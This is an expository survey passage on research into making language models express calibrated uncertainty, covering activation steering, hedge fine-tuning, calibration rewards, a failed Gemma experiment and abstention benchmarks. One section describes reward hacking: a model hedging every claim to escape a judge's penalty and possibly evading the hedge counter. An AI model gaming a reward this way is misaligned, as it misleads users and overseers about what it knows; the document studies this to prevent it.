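Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the part of the hidden states that determines how unsure an answer sounds. They gave three instruct models short factual questions, with a prompt meant to elicit expressions of uncertainty, and had a larger model rate how unsure each answer sounded. Like Cheng and colleagues, they computed a direction as the difference between two average hidden states, in this case the average for questions with the most doubtful-sounding answers minus the average for those with the most certain-sounding answers. They then added α times this direction to the hidden states. A positive α made the answers sound less certain, and a negative α made them sound more certain. The directions from three collections of questions were very similar.

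Ji and colleagues found that how unsure an answer sounded was only loosely related to the model's uncertainty, which they measured with semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals explain part of the mismatch. A model that always refuses a question sounds very unsure, but its semantic entropy is low because all its refusals mean the same thing.

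Ji and colleagues used the direction to add doubt to answers they had flagged as likely errors. They set α to the gap between the model's semantic entropy and how unsure it sounded, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the three collections. Before steering, almost no wrong answers contained a hedge.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors afterwards | Refusals | Right answers |
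|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but many became refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, only about a third of the reduction came from errors that the models now hedged.

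Some of the reduction in confident errors also came from disturbing the hidden states, regardless of direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states in random directions, confident errors fell by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the hedging direction. On TriviaQA, they fell by 3.2 points with random directions and 4.3 with the hedging direction.

The direction transfers well between similar questions. The direction from TriviaQA reduced confident errors on NQ-Open as much as NQ-Open's own direction did, and worked nearly as well on PopQA. But all three datasets consist of short factual questions. The method also requires sampling several answers to measure semantic entropy. When probes predicted the uncertainty instead, the reduction was only a little over half as large.

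### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

Stated confidence also seems to have its own direction. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on models with seven to eight billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated when told to rate itself without answering.

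The weights of each probe form a direction. Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, although both probes made useful predictions. This is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets (79).

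They also report that reasoning makes the two directions oppose each other. Using differences between average hidden states, they found a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when the prompt also told it to solve the problem. But they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the change may come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from reasoning.

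Steering also changed the confidence that models stated as a number. Miao and Ungar could move the Llama-3.1-8B base model's average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48% to 18% or 88%. They then used a probe to predict the model's accuracy on each question and set the steering strength so that the model would state roughly that number. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results mostly measure how well calibrated the probe is, since the steering makes the model repeat the probe's prediction.

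### Hedges chosen from sampled confidence

Steering requires access to the hidden states every time the model answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead train the model to choose suitable hedges itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. The researchers compute the sampled confidence of each answer from the other nine.
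3. They look up the hedge that people associate with that level, such as "somewhat doubtful" for 0.3 to 0.4 or "likely" for 0.55 to 0.7.
4. A second model works the hedge into the answer. In a cheaper version, a program adds a sentence such as "It is likely."
5. They fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't need labels showing which answers are right. It keeps all ten answers, right or wrong, so the model should learn to add hedges without changing its answers. Eikema and colleagues trained three instruct models on 5,654 questions from PopQA and tested them on other questions, using the faithfulness score of Yona, Aharoni and Geva.

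| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks for uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge within the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

A model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, which makes these scores look less impressive. But the trained OLMo 2 13B used the whole range of hedges. If it had used them at random in the same proportions, it would have scored only about 0.64, so its hedges seem to follow its sampled confidence.

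The gain held on two other collections, with scores of 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Both collections also consist of short factual questions, and Eikema and colleagues did not test other kinds of task.

The strongest hedges can also confuse readers. More than half of OLMo 2 13B's answers on PopQA were in the two lowest categories, "impossible" and "almost impossible". One answer was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." That is a strange reply to someone who asked who directed the film without mentioning Elsley, and "I don't know" would be clearer.

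Hedging on misconceptions that the model repeats every time would require training on which answers are right.

### A penalty for misplaced confidence

Ordinary RLVR rewards a right answer equally whether the model knew it or guessed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty, the same squared gap between confidence and correctness that Xu and colleagues used. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

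reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it says 60%, the penalty is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it says 100%, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, then

average penalty = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

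which is lowest when *q* = *p*. At that point the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model also earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could lose nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The form of the penalty also matters. Under a common alternative, −ln(the probability given to the actual outcome), a model with an even chance of being right would lose at least 0.69 on average, more than the 0.5 it can expect to earn for correctness. It would again do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

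Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed to answer. The new tasks in the table are six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
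|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate on HotpotQA, and its AUROC is 0.50. Both results would follow if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. RLCR made the stated confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy.

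RLCR's AUROC hardly changed on new tasks, but its ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, describes a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%. That matches the result on HotpotQA, but on new tasks the error fell by about half. Training on mathematics problems carried over less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25 on other tasks.

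RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. The reward seems to matter more than the analysis. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training lowered Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence from 0.87 to 0.40, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.523 to 0.045. Like a low ECE, a small gap doesn't show that the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

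Both methods were tested on stated numbers, so these results don't show whether they also make a model hedge more appropriately in ordinary prose.

### A failed attempt on Gemma

Training a model to state its confidence can fail if too few of the training examples express doubt. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including the result that would end the project.

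The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Cacioli turned the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. The plan included only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

That filter removed almost every example of low confidence, leaving nearly all targets close to 95%. The model therefore learned to output 95% regardless of the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan, Cacioli then had to stop.

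Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions. It was 0.501 in a control run with the targets shuffled between questions, so learning the format alone was not enough to produce the gain. The control makes the result more convincing, but Cacioli treats the result as exploratory because the second run was unplanned.

The retrained model nearly always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% confidence and 77% of the time at 95%, so the figures are useful as a warning but far too extreme as probabilities. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with or without the filter, so the false answers in the training data probably didn't cause the loss.

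Cacioli also claims that the model retained about three-quarters of the information in the ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But that AUROC comes from counting right answers, which requires the answer key. A model could observe only the agreement between samples, which would presumably give a lower AUROC.

On exam questions from MMLU, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but fine-tuning on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much about exam subjects. A change in the format of its answers may explain part of the rise. The control can't show whether it does, because Cacioli's program could read only 66 of the control's 498 answers.

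### Hedging to please a judge

The Brier penalty discourages needless doubt as well as overconfidence. A model that gives 50% confidence to a correct answer loses 0.25 points. But if the reward only penalizes false statements, a model can increase its reward by hedging everything. For example, a judge might deduct a point for "The car is red" when the car is blue, but deduct nothing for "The car is possibly red."

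*ClaimDiff-RL*, which trained a model to describe images, set a quota on hedges to prevent this. A program counts the hedges in each caption, including phrases such as "might be" and "hard to tell" and alternatives such as "red or blue". It allows one hedge per 90 words, and five hedges over that limit cut the reward by 39%. The judge is also told to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim.

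The program doesn't check whether a hedge is justified, so it penalizes extra hedges in a description of a blurred photograph as much as in a description of a sharp one. The penalty can therefore stop a model from hedging all the time, but it can't teach the model when to hedge. According to the paper, the model may also find ways to hedge that the program misses.

### Further preference training

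None of the main experiments on Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, RLCR or Gemma put the trained model through further preference training. Eikema and colleagues started from instruct models, as did Cacioli, so their results suggest that developers can add useful expressions of doubt after preference training, but don't show that those expressions would survive further preference training.

A reward model that penalises hedges could easily undo the gain. Suppose a model has learned to hedge on 80% of its low-confidence answers. That share would fall to 35% under the formula for the effect of a biased reward, with *d*/β at −2. Developers could avoid this by training for calibration last or by keeping a Brier penalty in the reward throughout.

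The direction that controls stated confidence seems to survive post-training. Miao and Ungar used directions from base models to steer the instruct versions, and the strongest negative steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence from 88% to 11%. However, a model can keep the ability to sound unsure but lose a learned habit of doing so at the right time.

Another option is to add hedges after the model has answered. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first estimate how confident an answer sounds to readers, including how much readers would disagree about how confident it sounds. They adjust that estimate using answers already marked right or wrong, look up hedges that convey the adjusted level, and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment.

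Later training of the answering model can't remove hedges that another model adds afterwards, though the adjustment may need to be refitted. If the original answers all sound equally certain, the adjustment will give them all much the same hedge. Yeh and colleagues' method can start from token probabilities or sampled answers instead of tone, and these may vary even when the tone doesn't.

### Guessing in current models

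Admitting ignorance is the strongest way for a model to express doubt, and current models differ greatly in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of factual knowledge whose score counts wrong answers against a model. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is roughly

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort couldn't answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, Artificial Analysis had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

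A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model declines mainly when it is likely to be wrong, because the rate counts all declined questions alike, including those the model could have answered correctly. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and it declines 38 of the other 40 and gets 2 wrong. If it also declines 3 of the 60, its hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions) is 2 ÷ 43, or 4.7%. If it declines 30 of the 60, the rate falls to 2 ÷ 70, or 2.9%, but the AUROC for declining as a sign of error also falls, from 0.95 to 0.73.

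One version of the leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 was near the top, with a score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three-quarters of those it didn't get right. A model can therefore do well on this test by knowing a lot, even if it often guesses.

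We also can't tell from the rates which kind of training makes a model decline to answer, because the models differ in size, knowledge and effort settings as well as in their post-training. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led the first results mainly because of its accuracy, and hallucination rates were still high. The low rates of the Gemini 4 models suggest that a developer can change this behaviour considerably between generations, but they don't show whether Google did so by rewarding calibrated confidence, rewarding refusals or using some other method.
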